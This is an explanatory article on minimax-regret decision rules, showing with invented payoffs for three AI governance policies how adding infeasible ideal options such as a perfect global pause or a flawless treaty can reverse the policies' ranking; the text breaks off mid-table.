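# How infeasible ideal options change minimax-regret rankings of AI policies

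## What is minimax regret, and where does its benchmark come from?

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between policies when nobody can say how likely the possible futures are. It scores each policy by how far it could fall short of the best option on a list, so the score depends partly on which options are on the list. If a list of AI policies includes one that nobody can carry out, such as a perfectly enforced global pause on AI development, the ranking of the realistic policies can change.

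### Scenarios, payoffs and regret

A *scenario* is one way the uncertain facts could turn out; the decision maker does not choose it. A *payoff* is a number for how good the outcome of a policy is in a given scenario, higher being better. The *menu* is the list of options that an analysis covers. The economist Charles Manski, who has applied decision theory to public policy for some twenty-five years, calls the same things states of nature, welfare and the choice set. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, starts from a simple difficulty. Suppose policy A does better in one scenario and policy B does better in another, and nobody knows which scenario is the true one. Then "pick the policy with the highest payoff" is an instruction that nobody can follow, and the most anyone can hope for is a reasonable substitute. (Dominance is the easy exception.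 If one policy pays at least as much as another in every scenario, and more in at least one, decision theorists agree that the worse policy should go.)

Minimax regret is one such substitute. Take a scenario and find the highest payoff that any option on the menu reaches there: this is the *benchmark*. The *regret* of a policy in that scenario is the benchmark minus the policy's own payoff. Do this for every scenario, write down the largest regret of each policy, and choose the policy for which that figure is smallest. With *M* for the menu and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of policy *a* in scenario *s*:

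- benchmark: *B*(*s*) = the maximum of *u*(*d*, *s*) over all options *d* in *M*
- regret: *R*(*a*, *s*) = *B*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*)
- choice: the *a* in *M* for which the maximum of *R*(*a*, *s*) over all *s* is smallest

Regret in this sense is a subtraction, and it implies nothing about anybody's feelings.

This procedure uses the menu *M* both as the list of policies the decision maker picks from and as the source of the benchmark. Two better-known rules use the menu only as a list to pick from. *Maximin* picks the policy whose lowest payoff across scenarios is highest. *Expected value* multiplies each payoff by the probability of its scenario and picks the policy with the highest sum. Under both rules, a policy's score stays the same when other policies are added to or removed from the menu.

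### Three AI policies and two scenarios

Suppose a government must choose one of three policies. Under voluntary standards, AI companies write and police their own safety rules. Under strict national licensing, companies need a permit from a public agency to build any powerful system. Under a conditional slowdown, companies must slow development only after tests of a system give specified dangerous results. The government doesn't know whether advanced AI will be hard or easy to control. The payoffs below are fictitious and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic.

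| Policy | Payoff if AI is hard to control | Payoff if AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 10 | 90 |
| Strict national licensing | 30 | 60 |
| Conditional slowdown | 22 | 75 |
| **Benchmark** | **30** | **90** |

If AI is hard to control, strict licensing has the best payoff on the menu, 30. Voluntary standards fall short of it by 30 − 10 = 20 and the conditional slowdown by 30 − 22 = 8. If AI is easy to control, voluntary standards have the best payoff, 90. Licensing falls short of it by 90 − 60 = 30 and the slowdown by 90 − 75 = 15.

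| Policy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict national licensing | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Conditional slowdown | 8 | 15 | **15** |

Minimax regret recommends the conditional slowdown because it has the smallest of the three largest regrets. Two other rules, applied to the same six payoffs, each select a different policy. Maximin selects licensing, whose lowest payoff is 30, compared with 10 for voluntary standards and 22 for the slowdown. Expected value with equal probabilities selects voluntary standards, at 50, compared with 45 for licensing and 48.5 for the slowdown.

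Licensing sets the benchmark of 30 in one scenario, and voluntary standards set the benchmark of 90 in the other. The conditional slowdown wins, but both benchmarks used to calculate its regret come from the other two policies.

Minimax regret also assumes that a one-point difference in payoff matters equally in both scenarios. Otherwise, comparing a regret of 20 in one with a regret of 15 in the other would not make sense. Maximin doesn't need this assumption, because it requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

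In the textbook theory, Manski's planner faces a "predetermined" choice set, or menu, and the political, economic and physical environment determines which actions are feasible. The benchmark is therefore the best result the planner could have achieved, and regret is how much the planner loses by not knowing which scenario is true. If AI is hard to control, a government that knew this would adopt licensing and get 30, while one that didn't know and relied on voluntary standards would get 10, a regret of 20. In applied work, though, an analyst has to write the menu down, and the formula doesn't check whether the government could carry out each option.

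### Why do without probabilities?

Minimax regret is attractive because, unlike expected value, it does not require probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that AI is hard to control. The expected payoffs are 90 − 80*p* for voluntary standards, 60 − 30*p* for licensing and 75 − 53*p* for the conditional slowdown. Voluntary standards do best when *p* is below about 56 per cent, licensing when it is above about 65 per cent, and the slowdown only in the narrow band between. Three advisers who put *p* at 50, 60 and 70 per cent would back three different policies, and there is no long record of advanced AI systems to show which of them is right.

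*Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026), a university lecture on planning for climate risks, classes this sort of problem as deep uncertainty, where experts disagree even about which outcomes are possible. At the other end of its scale are well-measured hazards such as storm surges, for which past data yield probabilities. In between are problems for which experts supply the probabilities from judgement. The lecture concludes from earlier work on climate policy that whoever controls the probability assumptions controls the conclusion. Minimax regret avoids this by using no probabilities. Since neither of the two tables above contains a *p*, a sceptic and a pessimist about AI control can accept both.

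*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) is mainly about energy infrastructure, where British planners use minimax regret under the name "least worst regret". One of its examples is whether British homes will come to be heated by hydrogen or heat pumps, which depends on government action, technology and public attitudes. Anderson and Zachary see no reasonable way to attach probabilities to the outcome. Such planning decisions can also make or cost individual firms a great deal of money, so public bodies want a clear-cut procedure that protects them from suspicions of favouritism.

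Maximin doesn't need probabilities either, so Anderson and Zachary give another reason to prefer regret. Suppose that in one disaster scenario every policy does badly and the policies barely differ. Under maximin, we would still rank the policies by that scenario alone, and might give up large gains elsewhere for a tiny improvement in it. Under minimax regret, a scenario matters only to the extent that the choice of policy makes a difference there.

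The AI example shows a related weakness in maximin. If a benefit that arrives whichever policy the government adopts adds 80 to every payoff in the hard-to-control scenario, the payoffs there become 90, 110 and 102. The lowest payoffs are then 90 for voluntary standards, 60 for licensing and 75 for the slowdown, so maximin switches from licensing to voluntary standards even though the benefit doesn't depend on the policy. The regrets don't change, because the benchmark also rises by 80. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Choosing by worst cost, which is maximin stated in costs, gave an average cost of 0.3429, and minimax regret gave 0.3286. This advantage of about 4 per cent, in an artificial setting, is mild support for minimax regret at most.

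Even without probabilities, somebody still has to choose which scenarios go into the table, and any one of them can determine the result, however improbable it is. Doss-Gollin calls the claim that such methods avoid probabilities "at best, incomplete". Anderson and Zachary go further, arguing that in many cases planners replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary handful of scenarios. The AI example uses two scenarios to keep it easy to follow, and adding a third could change the answer.

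### Savage's proposal and Chernoff's objection

Minimax regret grew out of a dispute in mathematical statistics. In 1950 Abraham Wald recommended judging a procedure by its worst case when no probability distribution over the scenarios is available. When outcomes are stated as payoffs, this rule is called maximin. Leonard Savage criticized it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and proposed regret instead. He wrote that Wald's rule was "ultra-pessimistic" and could lead to the absurd result that no amount of evidence would change what a person did.

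Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* shows with a short calculation how maximin and minimax regret differ in medical trials. A health service has an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one whose rate might be higher or lower. Under maximin, the service gives everybody the old treatment, however many patients in the trial recover on the new one, because the trial can't completely rule out that the new one is worse. Minimax regret comes close to the common-sense policy of using whichever treatment has the better record. The two rules coincide in special cases, such as when the benchmark is the same in every scenario. Regret is then a constant minus the payoff, so minimizing the maximum regret is the same as maximizing the minimum payoff.

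Also in 1951, the mathematician John Milnor began to study such rules using axioms. His RAND Corporation memorandum *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared criteria for playing against nature, an opponent with no aims of its own. The axiomatic method is to list general requirements that a sensible rule should meet, then work out which rules meet them. It suits the complaint made about minimax regret ever since, which is that the rule fails one such requirement.

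In 1954, Herman Chernoff observed that minimax regret may select the third of four strategies, but may select the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He considered this a very serious defect because an undesirable strategy should not influence the choice among the others. Manski (2019) reprints the passage in *Econometrics for Decision Making*.

The same thing happens in the AI example, where every option is realistic. Suppose the legislature rules out strict licensing, which the government was not going to adopt anyway. The benchmark in the hard-to-control scenario drops from 30 to 22, the payoff of the conditional slowdown. Voluntary standards now fall short there by 12 instead of 20. The slowdown still falls short by 15 in the easy scenario, so voluntary standards win. Voluntary standards beat each of the other two policies in a pairwise comparison (12 against 15 for the slowdown,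 and 20 against 30 for strict licensing), but lose when all three are compared.

### Two versions of independence

Minimax regret here violates a requirement called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Writers use the name for two requirements, one stronger than the other, sometimes within a single paper.

In the *choice version*, adding an option must not change the choice unless the decision maker chooses the new option. Anderson and Zachary use this version when they introduce the problem. It concerns only the top-ranked option. If the government would choose voluntary standards over the conditional slowdown, then once licensing is also available, it may choose licensing or stay with voluntary standards, but it may not switch to the conditional slowdown.

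The *ranking version* requires that adding any option, chosen or not, leave the order of any two others unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related decision rule, shows the menu as a subscript on the preference sign. The requirement is then that *f* ranks at least as high as *g* relative to the menu *M* if and only if it does so relative to *M* with one more option added. To prove a theorem about regret, Anderson and Zachary rely on a closely related condition, that changing the costs of a third option must not change the order of the other two.

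A choice of restaurant shows the difference between the two versions. Two friends prefer Thai food to pizza, then hear of a new Indian restaurant. If the news makes them choose pizza, they violate the choice version, because the Indian restaurant changed their decision even though they didn't choose it. Suppose instead that they choose the Indian restaurant, but hearing of it also moves pizza ahead of Thai food as their second choice. This satisfies the choice version, because they chose the new option, but it violates the ranking version. The change in second place matters in practice only if the Indian restaurant turns out to be closed. They will then eat pizza, even though they preferred Thai food before they heard of the Indian restaurant.

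The ranking version is stricter. If adding an option never changes the order of the existing ones, then (ties aside) the old favourite stays ahead of its old rivals and only the newcomer can displace it, as the choice version requires. The reverse does not hold, as the example of the friends and their pizza shows. Minimax regret violates both versions when strict licensing is added or removed, because the winner changes and so does the order of voluntary standards and the conditional slowdown. An ideal option may also rank first, like the restaurant that turns out to be shut, and then only the ranking version constrains the order of the policies that a government could adopt.

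## How can an option nobody can carry out change the order of those that can be?

When the legislature ruled out strict licensing, one benchmark fell and the recommendation changed from the conditional slowdown to voluntary standards. Adding an option can also change the recommendation, by raising a benchmark. The largest increases tend to come from *ideal options*, which an analyst describes by a perfect outcome that no available action can guarantee. An example is "a global pause that everybody obeys". A government can propose a global pause, but the proposal may lead to partial compliance, secret projects or no agreement at all.

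An ideal option can enter an analysis without anyone listing it. For each possible state of the world, the climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares every candidate schedule of emissions cuts with the one that would do best in that state. This is a sensible way to set a benchmark, but if such a calculation permits cuts faster than any government could deliver, the benchmark comes from an ideal option that nobody has had to defend as a policy.

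### Adding a perfectly enforced global pause

Suppose an analyst adds a fourth option to the three AI policies, in which every country stops developing more powerful AI systems, no company or army cheats, and the pause lasts until researchers know how to control what they build. Its payoff is 80 if AI is hard to control, because the pause averts most of the danger, and 15 if AI is easy to control, because the world then goes without the benefits needlessly. These payoffs are made up, as are the earlier ones and those of the other ideal options below.

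People do propose halts of roughly this kind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) has a chapter on an "off switch" and a halt to AI development. The chapter's topics include how international a halt would need to be, how governments could use computing hardware to control development, and how to secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system). The payoff of 80 is for a halt in which all these problems have been solved and the solutions hold everywhere.

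The new option raises the benchmark by 50 in the hard-to-control scenario, where it scores 80 and licensing, the previous best, scores 30. It doesn't change the benchmark in the easy scenario, where it scores 15 and voluntary standards score 90.

| Policy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 80 − 10 = 70 | 90 − 90 = 0 | 70 |
| Strict national licensing | 80 − 30 = 50 | 90 − 60 = 30 | **50** |
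| Conditional slowdown | 80 − 22 = 58 | 90 − 75 = 15 | 58 |
| Perfect global pause | 80 − 80 = 0 | 90 − 15 = 75 | 75 |

Strict licensing now has the smallest maximum regret and replaces the conditional slowdown as the recommended policy. The pause ranks last, so minimax regret wouldn't recommend it even if the government could carry it out. Yet including it makes the government switch from one realistic policy to another, which the choice version of IIA forbids.

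The only effect of the pause's low payoff in the easy scenario is to keep the pause from winning. Any payoff below 40 there would give the pause a regret above 50 and leave licensing ranked first.

Including the pause also changes what regret measures. Without the pause, the slowdown's regret of 8 in the hard scenario is regret as Manski understands it, the loss from not knowing which scenario is true. With the pause included, the slowdown's regret there is 58. Learning the truth would still gain the government only 8 points, because it could gain the other 50 only by carrying out the pause, which it cannot do. Licensing has a regret of 50 in that scenario even though it is the best option the government can carry out.

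### Replacing the pause with frictionless deployment

Replacing the pause with an optimist's ideal option, frictionless worldwide deployment, has the opposite effect. In this option, every country and industry adopts advanced AI at once, without accidents, delays or public resistance. If AI is easy to control, this is worth 100, ten more than voluntary standards. If AI is hard to control, it ends in disaster and is worth 0. The benchmarks are now 100 if AI is easy to control and 30 if it is hard to control.

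| Policy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 30 − 10 = 20 | 100 − 90 = 10 | **20** |
| Strict national licensing | 30 − 30 = 0 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 40 |
| Conditional slowdown | 30 − 22 = 8 | 100 − 75 = 25 | 25 |
| Frictionless deployment | 30 − 0 = 30 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 30 |

Voluntary standards now rank first and deployment ranks third of four, so the added option has again changed which policy wins, even though it doesn't win itself. With the same three realistic policies and the same six payoffs, the slowdown wins on the original menu, licensing wins when only the pause is added, and voluntary standards win when only deployment is added. If the analyst includes both ideal options, the benchmarks are 80 and 100, and licensing wins with a largest regret of 50, so adding both doesn't restore the slowdown to first place.

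Someone could deliberately produce any of the three results by choosing which infeasible option to include. An analyst could also do this unintentionally. One worried about catastrophe will naturally think of the perfect pause, and one worried about lost growth of perfect deployment, and each may believe that a longer menu makes the study more thorough.

Theorists have responded by no longer treating minimax regret as a single ranking of options. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) replaces the fixed order of preference with a choice function, a rule that gives the options a person would pick from each menu. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) starts from choices out of menus for the same reason. In the AI example, the claim that the slowdown ranks above licensing is incomplete until someone specifies the menu.

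### Why the order changes

Within any one scenario, an added option can't change the order of the realistic policies. Regret is measured against the same benchmark for every policy, so if the benchmark rises by 50, each policy's regret does too. In the hard scenario, adding the pause raises the regrets of licensing, the slowdown and voluntary standards from 0, 8 and 20 to 50, 58 and 70, leaving their order and the gaps between them unchanged. Anderson and Zachary use this equal shift as a step in proving a more general theorem about regret.

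The order changes because minimax regret ranks each policy by its largest regret. On the original menu, the largest regrets of licensing (30) and the slowdown (15) both came from the easy scenario. Adding the pause raises every regret in the hard scenario by 50, so all three policies now have their largest regret there. The ranking then depends only on those regrets, which are 50, 58 and 70, and the 30 points by which licensing falls short of voluntary standards in the easy scenario no longer affect it.

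Including frictionless deployment adds 10 to every policy's regret in the easy scenario. Licensing and the slowdown have their largest regrets there, so their scores rise to 40 and 25. Voluntary standards have their largest regret in the hard scenario, so their score stays at 20.

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, a study of electricity planning, finds it "somewhat illogical" that the rest of the list should matter in this way. This dependence also undoes Anderson and Zachary's argument for preferring minimax regret to maximin, that a scenario should count only as far as the choice of policy makes a difference there. Suppose the payoffs if AI is hard to control were 10 for voluntary standards, 11 for the slowdown and 12 for licensing, with the easy scenario as before. The choice of policy then barely matters in the hard scenario, and minimax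 regret gives that scenario little weight. Voluntary standards win with a largest regret of 2, compared with 15 for the slowdown and 30 for licensing. Adding the perfect pause, which is unavailable but would do far better in the hard scenario, raises the regrets there to 70, 69 and 68. These are now each policy's largest regret, so the hard scenario alone decides the ranking, and licensing wins. Compared with voluntary standards, the government gains 2 points if AI is hard to control and loses 30 if it is easy.

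The order can change because minimax regret takes the maximum of each policy's regrets; the subtraction used to calculate regret can't change it alone. Suppose the government put the probability of each scenario at one half and chose the policy with the lowest average regret. On the original menu of the worked example, the averages are 10 for voluntary standards, 11.5 for the slowdown and 15 for licensing. Adding the pause raises each average by 25, to 35, 36.5 and 40. The order can't change, whatever the probabilities, because within each scenario the pause adds the same amount to every policy's regret, so every weighted average also rises by the same amount.

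The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung point out that, with a single probability distribution, minimizing expected regret orders options in the same way as maximizing expected payoff. In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), the economist Jörg Stoye proposes treating failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as the observable sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that a person doesn't reduce to a single probability distribution. On this view, the reversals are to be expected from somebody who minimizes the largest regret and has no such distribution, though this explanation offers little reassurance to a government whose recommendation has just changed.

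### A test for any two policies

For two scenarios, a short formula gives the order of any two policies on any menu. Take policies *X* and *Y*, and suppose that *X* does better in the easy scenario and *Y* in the hard one. (If one of them did better in both, its largest regret would be smaller on every menu.) Define four quantities:

- *a* = how far *X* beats *Y* in the easy scenario
- *b* = how far *X* loses to *Y* in the hard scenario
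- *e*, the easy gap = the benchmark in the easy scenario minus *X*'s payoff there
- *h*, the hard gap = the benchmark in the hard scenario minus *Y*'s payoff there

Each gap is the distance from the benchmark to the better of the two policies in that scenario. The regrets are then:

| | Regret if hard | Regret if easy |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | *h* + *b* | *e* |
| *Y* | *h* | *e* + *a* |

Since *a* and *b* are positive, the largest of these four entries must be either *h* + *b*, which belongs to *X*, or *e* + *a*, which belongs to *Y*. The policy with the largest entry ranks lower. So *X* ranks above *Y* exactly when *h* + *b* < *e* + *a*, or, after rearranging:

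*h* − *e* < *a* − *b*

The right-hand side depends only on the two policies. The left-hand side contains all the influence of the rest of the menu.

When *X* and *Y* are the only options, one of them sets each benchmark, both gaps are zero, and the test reduces to *a* > *b*, which is equivalent to comparing the two policies' average payoffs across the two scenarios. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has a related result for a planner who knows how good the status quo is but knows only upper and lower bounds for a proposed policy. Minimax regret makes the same choice as an expected-value planner who takes the proposal's expected payoff to be the midpoint of the bounds. Adding other options to the menu shifts the comparison between *X* and *Y* against one of them, and the size of the shift is *h* − *e*.

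The table below applies the test to the three pairs of realistic policies. In each pair, the first policy ranks higher when *h* − *e* is smaller than *a* − *b*.

| Pair | *a* − *b* | *h* − *e*, original menu | *h* − *e*, with pause | *h* − *e*, with deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards, slowdown | 15 − 12 = 3 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 58 − 0 = 58 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Slowdown, licensing | 15 − 8 = 7 | 0 − 15 = −15 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 0 − 25 = −25 |
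| Voluntary standards, licensing | 30 − 20 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 50 − 0 = 50 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

On the original menu, the slowdown ranks above voluntary standards because 8 is more than 3. Adding frictionless deployment lowers the 8 to −2, which reverses their order. Adding the pause reverses the order of the slowdown and licensing, because 35 is more than 7, and the order of voluntary standards and licensing, because 50 is more than 10.

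The test also works on a published example that doesn't involve an ideal option. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake or ten, and the client will tolerate only one. Continuing the delivery yields 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes yields 0 either way. Opening the container to check yields 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. The largest regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each of the other options, so the robot should check.

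Halpern and Leung then add an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, 20,000 with one broken cupcake and −20,000 with ten. This raises the benchmark for one broken cupcake by 10,000. The largest regret of checking rises to 14,999, but that of continuing stays at 10,000, because its regret with ten broken cupcakes was already that high. The robot should now continue, even though the new option itself has a largest regret of 20,000, the same as going back. In terms of the test, *a* − *b* for continuing against checking is 4,999 − 5,001 = −2, and the new option moves *h* − *e* from 4,999 to −5,001.

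The regret calculation ignores feasibility, so a real but reckless gamble can change the ranking just as an impossible option can. In the robot example, nobody claims that the new option is impossible. Ideal options deserve special attention because analysts can give them payoffs beyond what is achievable, and because analysts can't justify them as benchmarks in the usual way, by saying that the decision maker could have achieved them.

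With three or more scenarios, one subtraction is no longer enough, and the analyst has to recompute the table. Zachary proved that two scenarios still determine the result when the decision is a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to buy, and each scenario's cost curve is convex (bowl-shaped). This is not guaranteed when the choice is among separate policies. Anderson and Zachary built an example with three projects and five scenarios in which leaving out any one scenario changes the choice.

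### How good does the added option have to be?

The test also gives the *switching values*, the payoffs an added option must exceed in one scenario to change the recommendation from the slowdown to another realistic policy.

With the easy benchmark held at 90, the ranking of the slowdown and licensing depends on the hard benchmark. For licensing, *a* − *b* is 7 and the easy gap is 90 − 75 = 15, so the slowdown ranks higher as long as the hard gap is below 22. Licensing's payoff in the hard scenario is 30, so this holds while the hard benchmark is below 52. At 52 the two options tie, with largest regrets of 30 each, and above 52 licensing ranks higher.

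In the easy scenario, a high enough payoff for the ideal option moves voluntary standards ahead of the slowdown. For this pair, *a* − *b* is 3 and the hard gap is 30 − 22 = 8, so the easy gap must exceed 8 − 3 = 5. Voluntary standards have an easy payoff of 90, so the order switches when the ideal option's payoff passes 95. At 95, the two policies tie with a maximum regret of 20.

Both figures assume that the added option raises one benchmark and isn't itself chosen. An option worth 50 in the hard scenario and 85 in the easy one is below both switching values, but minimax regret would select it because its largest regret is only 5.

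The perfect pause, at 80, is well above its switching value of 52. An analyst could lower it to 60 to allow for some cheating and licensing would still win, but at 50 the slowdown would win. Frictionless deployment, at 100, is only 5 points above its switching value. A critic who thinks the analyst has overrated it by 6 points can overturn the recommendation of voluntary standards without disputing anything about those standards.

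In this example one number, the easy benchmark minus the hard benchmark, determines the whole order of the realistic policies. Putting their payoffs into the test gives:

| Easy benchmark minus hard benchmark | Order of the realistic policies |
|---|---|
| More than 65 | Voluntary standards, slowdown, licensing |
| Between 50 and 65 | Slowdown, voluntary standards, licensing |
| Between 38 and 50 | Slowdown, licensing, voluntary standards |
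| Less than 38 | Licensing, slowdown, voluntary standards |

The original menu has a difference of 90 − 30 = 60. Adding the pause lowers it to 10, while adding deployment instead raises it to 70. A weaker pause, worth 45 in the hard scenario, would lower it to 45. The slowdown would still rank first, but licensing would overtake voluntary standards for second place. The ranking version of IIA can therefore fail even when the recommendation stays the same.

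The table also implies that even a wildly unrealistic option can leave the order unchanged. Suppose we add a perfect method for testing AI systems that scores 20 points more than the best realistic policy in each scenario, which gives it 50 in one and 110 in the other. The difference between the benchmarks is still 60. Every realistic policy's largest regret rises by 20, to 35 for the slowdown, 40 for voluntary standards and 50 for licensing, so their order stays the same. An ideal option changes the order by being much further ahead of the realistic policies in one scenario than in the other. Perfect pauses and perfect deployments tend to have this uneven lead because people invent them with one scenario in mind.

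### A flawless treaty as the standard of comparison

The analyst could instead measure the three realistic policies against a single ideal option, a flawless international treaty. The treaty would secure nearly all the benefits of AI and avoid nearly all the dangers whether AI turns out hard or easy to control, so its payoff is 95 in both scenarios. The analyst knows that the government can't simply adopt the treaty and uses it only as a benchmark.

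The textbook definition of minimax regret uses the same menu of options for setting benchmarks and for choosing, so including an infeasible option requires a small extension. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) provides one by using separate menus for the two. The paper introduces the separation to handle plans that were available at the start but have since become impossible, and it applies equally well to the treaty.

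| Policy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | 95 − 10 = 85 | 95 − 90 = 5 | 85 |
| Strict national licensing | 95 − 30 = 65 | 95 − 60 = 35 | **65** |
| Conditional slowdown | 95 − 22 = 73 | 95 − 75 = 20 | 73 |

Regret is now 95 minus the payoff in both scenarios, so minimax regret gives the same ranking as maximin. Licensing comes first, slowdown second and voluntary standards third, because their lowest payoffs are 30, 22 and 10. The analyst produced this order just by choosing a different standard of comparison.

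Although the treaty is worth 95 in both scenarios, it raises the benchmark by 65 in the hard scenario and by only 5 in the easy one, which makes the two benchmarks equal. A treaty worth 90 or 1,000 in both scenarios would also make them equal, so it would give the same order.

*Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013) notes an advantage of having an option that is best in every state, which is that regret measured against it is absolute and no longer depends on the menu. With the treaty as a fixed benchmark, adding the perfect pause wouldn't change the regrets of the realistic policies, since 80 and 15 are both below 95. If the legislature ruled out licensing, the slowdown would still beat voluntary standards, 73 to 85, whereas on the original menu ruling out licensing reversed their order. Halpern and Leung prove the matching property for choices, that a favourite option remains a favourite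 when others become unavailable, as long as the benchmark menu stays fixed.

So the least realistic of the ideal options gives the most stable ranking, but it also changes which rule the analyst is using. A government that picked minimax regret because maximin seemed too pessimistic would unknowingly be applying maximin under the name of minimax regret.

If the treaty were available, minimax regret would choose it, with a regret of 0 in both scenarios. This wouldn't violate the choice version of IIA, because the option that displaced the slowdown is the new one. It would violate the ranking version, because adding the treaty moves licensing from last to first among the other three policies. The new order matters because a government can only try for a treaty. If the attempt fails and the government turns to the next policy on the list, it will adopt strict licensing, whereas it would have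 chosen the conditional slowdown from the original menu.

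## Which added options can change the result, and how far?

The perfect pause, frictionless deployment and the flawless treaty all changed the order of the realistic policies. Each does better than every realistic policy in at least one scenario, which an added option must do to change their order.

### Options that leave every benchmark alone

Suppose the government also considers mandatory incident reporting, under which AI companies must tell a public agency about accidents and near misses. Its invented payoffs are 12 if AI is hard to control and 85 if it is easy. Licensing still sets the benchmark of 30 in the hard case, and voluntary standards still set the benchmark of 90 in the easy case, so the largest regrets of the three original policies stay at 15 for the slowdown, 20 for voluntary standards and 30 for licensing. Reporting has regrets of 18 and 5, so it ranks second, behind the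 slowdown. With payoffs of 20 and 80, it would rank first with a largest regret of 10, but the other three would keep their order.

Stoye's account of minimax regret includes an axiom called *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*, under which such options are harmless. If in every scenario some option on the old menu does at least as well as every new one, the axiom requires that the decision maker either keep the same choice among the old options or choose only new ones. According to Anderson and Zachary, Stoye's eight axioms together force a decision maker to use minimax regret, and two of them replace IIA. One is the axiom above, and the other keeps IIA for menus without uncertainty, where each option has the same outcome in every scenario.

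The axiom is still in use. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* studies researchers who commit to a decision rule before seeing their data and want to depart from it afterwards. It takes seven conditions from Stoye unchanged, including this axiom, and adds two. Its second theorem shows that all nine together characterize a version of minimax regret that a researcher has no reason to abandon after seeing the data.

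An analyst worried about infeasible options can therefore start with the ones that set a benchmark. But whether an option sets one depends on what else is on the menu. The slowdown sets none on the original menu, but it sets the benchmark in the hard scenario if the legislature rules out licensing. Duplicates can also hide an option's effect. If the menu contains two versions of the perfect pause, each worth 80 in the hard scenario, deleting either one changes nothing, because the benchmark is still 80 with the other. An analyst who tests the menu by deleting one option at a time would conclude that neither version affects the result, although together they move the recommendation from the slowdown to licensing.

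### How to make a chosen policy win

Adding an option that raises a benchmark can have a very large effect. Anderson and Zachary show in their Lemma 1 that if a policy is strictly best in just one scenario, an analyst can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a single option.

The proof is short. Call the policy *T* and the scenario in which it is best *k*, and let *G* be any number larger than every regret in the existing table. The new option pays *G* more than *T* in scenario *k*, and in every other scenario it falls more than *G* below the benchmark. Then:

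- In scenario *k* the benchmark rises by *G*. The regret of *T* there goes from 0 to *G*. Every other existing policy already had some regret there, so it ends up above *G*.
- In the other scenarios the benchmarks stay put, so the regrets of *T* are still below *G*. Its largest regret is therefore exactly *G*.
- The new option has a regret above *G* in every scenario except *k*.

So *T* has the smallest maximum regret. The perfect pause is an option of this kind for licensing, with *G* = 50. It scores 80 in the hard scenario, 50 more than licensing, and 15 in the easy one, more than 50 below the benchmark of 90. The recipe sets a higher value than necessary in the hard scenario, where anything above the switching value of 52 was enough to put licensing ahead of the slowdown.

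Once such an option is added, scenario *k* alone determines the order of the existing policies, as the hard scenario did when the pause was added. The winner can do arbitrarily badly in other scenarios. If licensing were worth −1,000 instead of 60 in the easy scenario, its regret there would be 1,090. Adding a pause that beat licensing by 1,100 in the hard scenario, and did even worse than licensing in the easy one, would still put licensing first, with a maximum regret of 1,100 against the slowdown's 1,108. A real option can't be improved without limit to produce such a result, but the lemma doesn't require the new option to be feasible.

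The proof printed in the 2022 preprint uses different constants, and they don't always work. Applied to licensing in the AI example, they give the new option a payoff of 50 in the hard scenario and 10 in the easy one. The slowdown then still beats licensing, 28 to 30. The trouble is that these constants add only 20 points of regret in the hard scenario, while licensing already has a regret of 30 in the easy one. The lemma itself is sound, because the proof above makes *G* larger than every existing regret. (It does fail for a variant of the rule that measures regret from the median option instead of the best one.)

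Lemma 1 doesn't cover a compromise such as the conditional slowdown, which is best in neither scenario. But an analyst who can add one option for each scenario can promote compromises too. The analyst picks a number *c* larger than the compromise's largest regret. For each scenario, the analyst then adds an option that scores *c* higher than the compromise in that scenario and far lower in the others. The compromise's regret is now exactly *c* in every scenario. Any option that does worse than the compromise in some scenario has a regret greater than *c* there, so it loses.

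To make the slowdown win with *c* = 60, the analyst needs to add one option worth 82 if AI is hard to control and another worth 135 if it is easy. The slowdown's largest regret is then 60, compared with 72 for voluntary standards and 75 for licensing. An analyst who invents enough options can therefore make any of the three policies win.

Dominated policies are the exception, because their regrets are never smaller than those of the policies that dominate them, whatever the menu.

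### An unchosen project that decides the fate of another

Governments often choose a package of measures instead of a single policy, and an option can then do its damage as part of a package. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, X, Y and Z, and three scenarios, A, B and C. A planner may carry out any selection of the projects, including none, and the effects simply add up. They state the example in costs. With the signs reversed, the payoffs are:

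| Project | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

Three projects, X, Y and Z, allow eight possible selections. The best result in scenario A is 1, from X alone or X with Z. The best result is 3 in scenario B, from X with Y, and 4 in scenario C, from Y with Z. Without project Z, only four selections remain, and the best result in scenario C falls to 2, from Y alone. The best results in scenarios A and B don't change.

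| Selection | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C, Z on offer | Largest | Regret in C, no Z | Largest |
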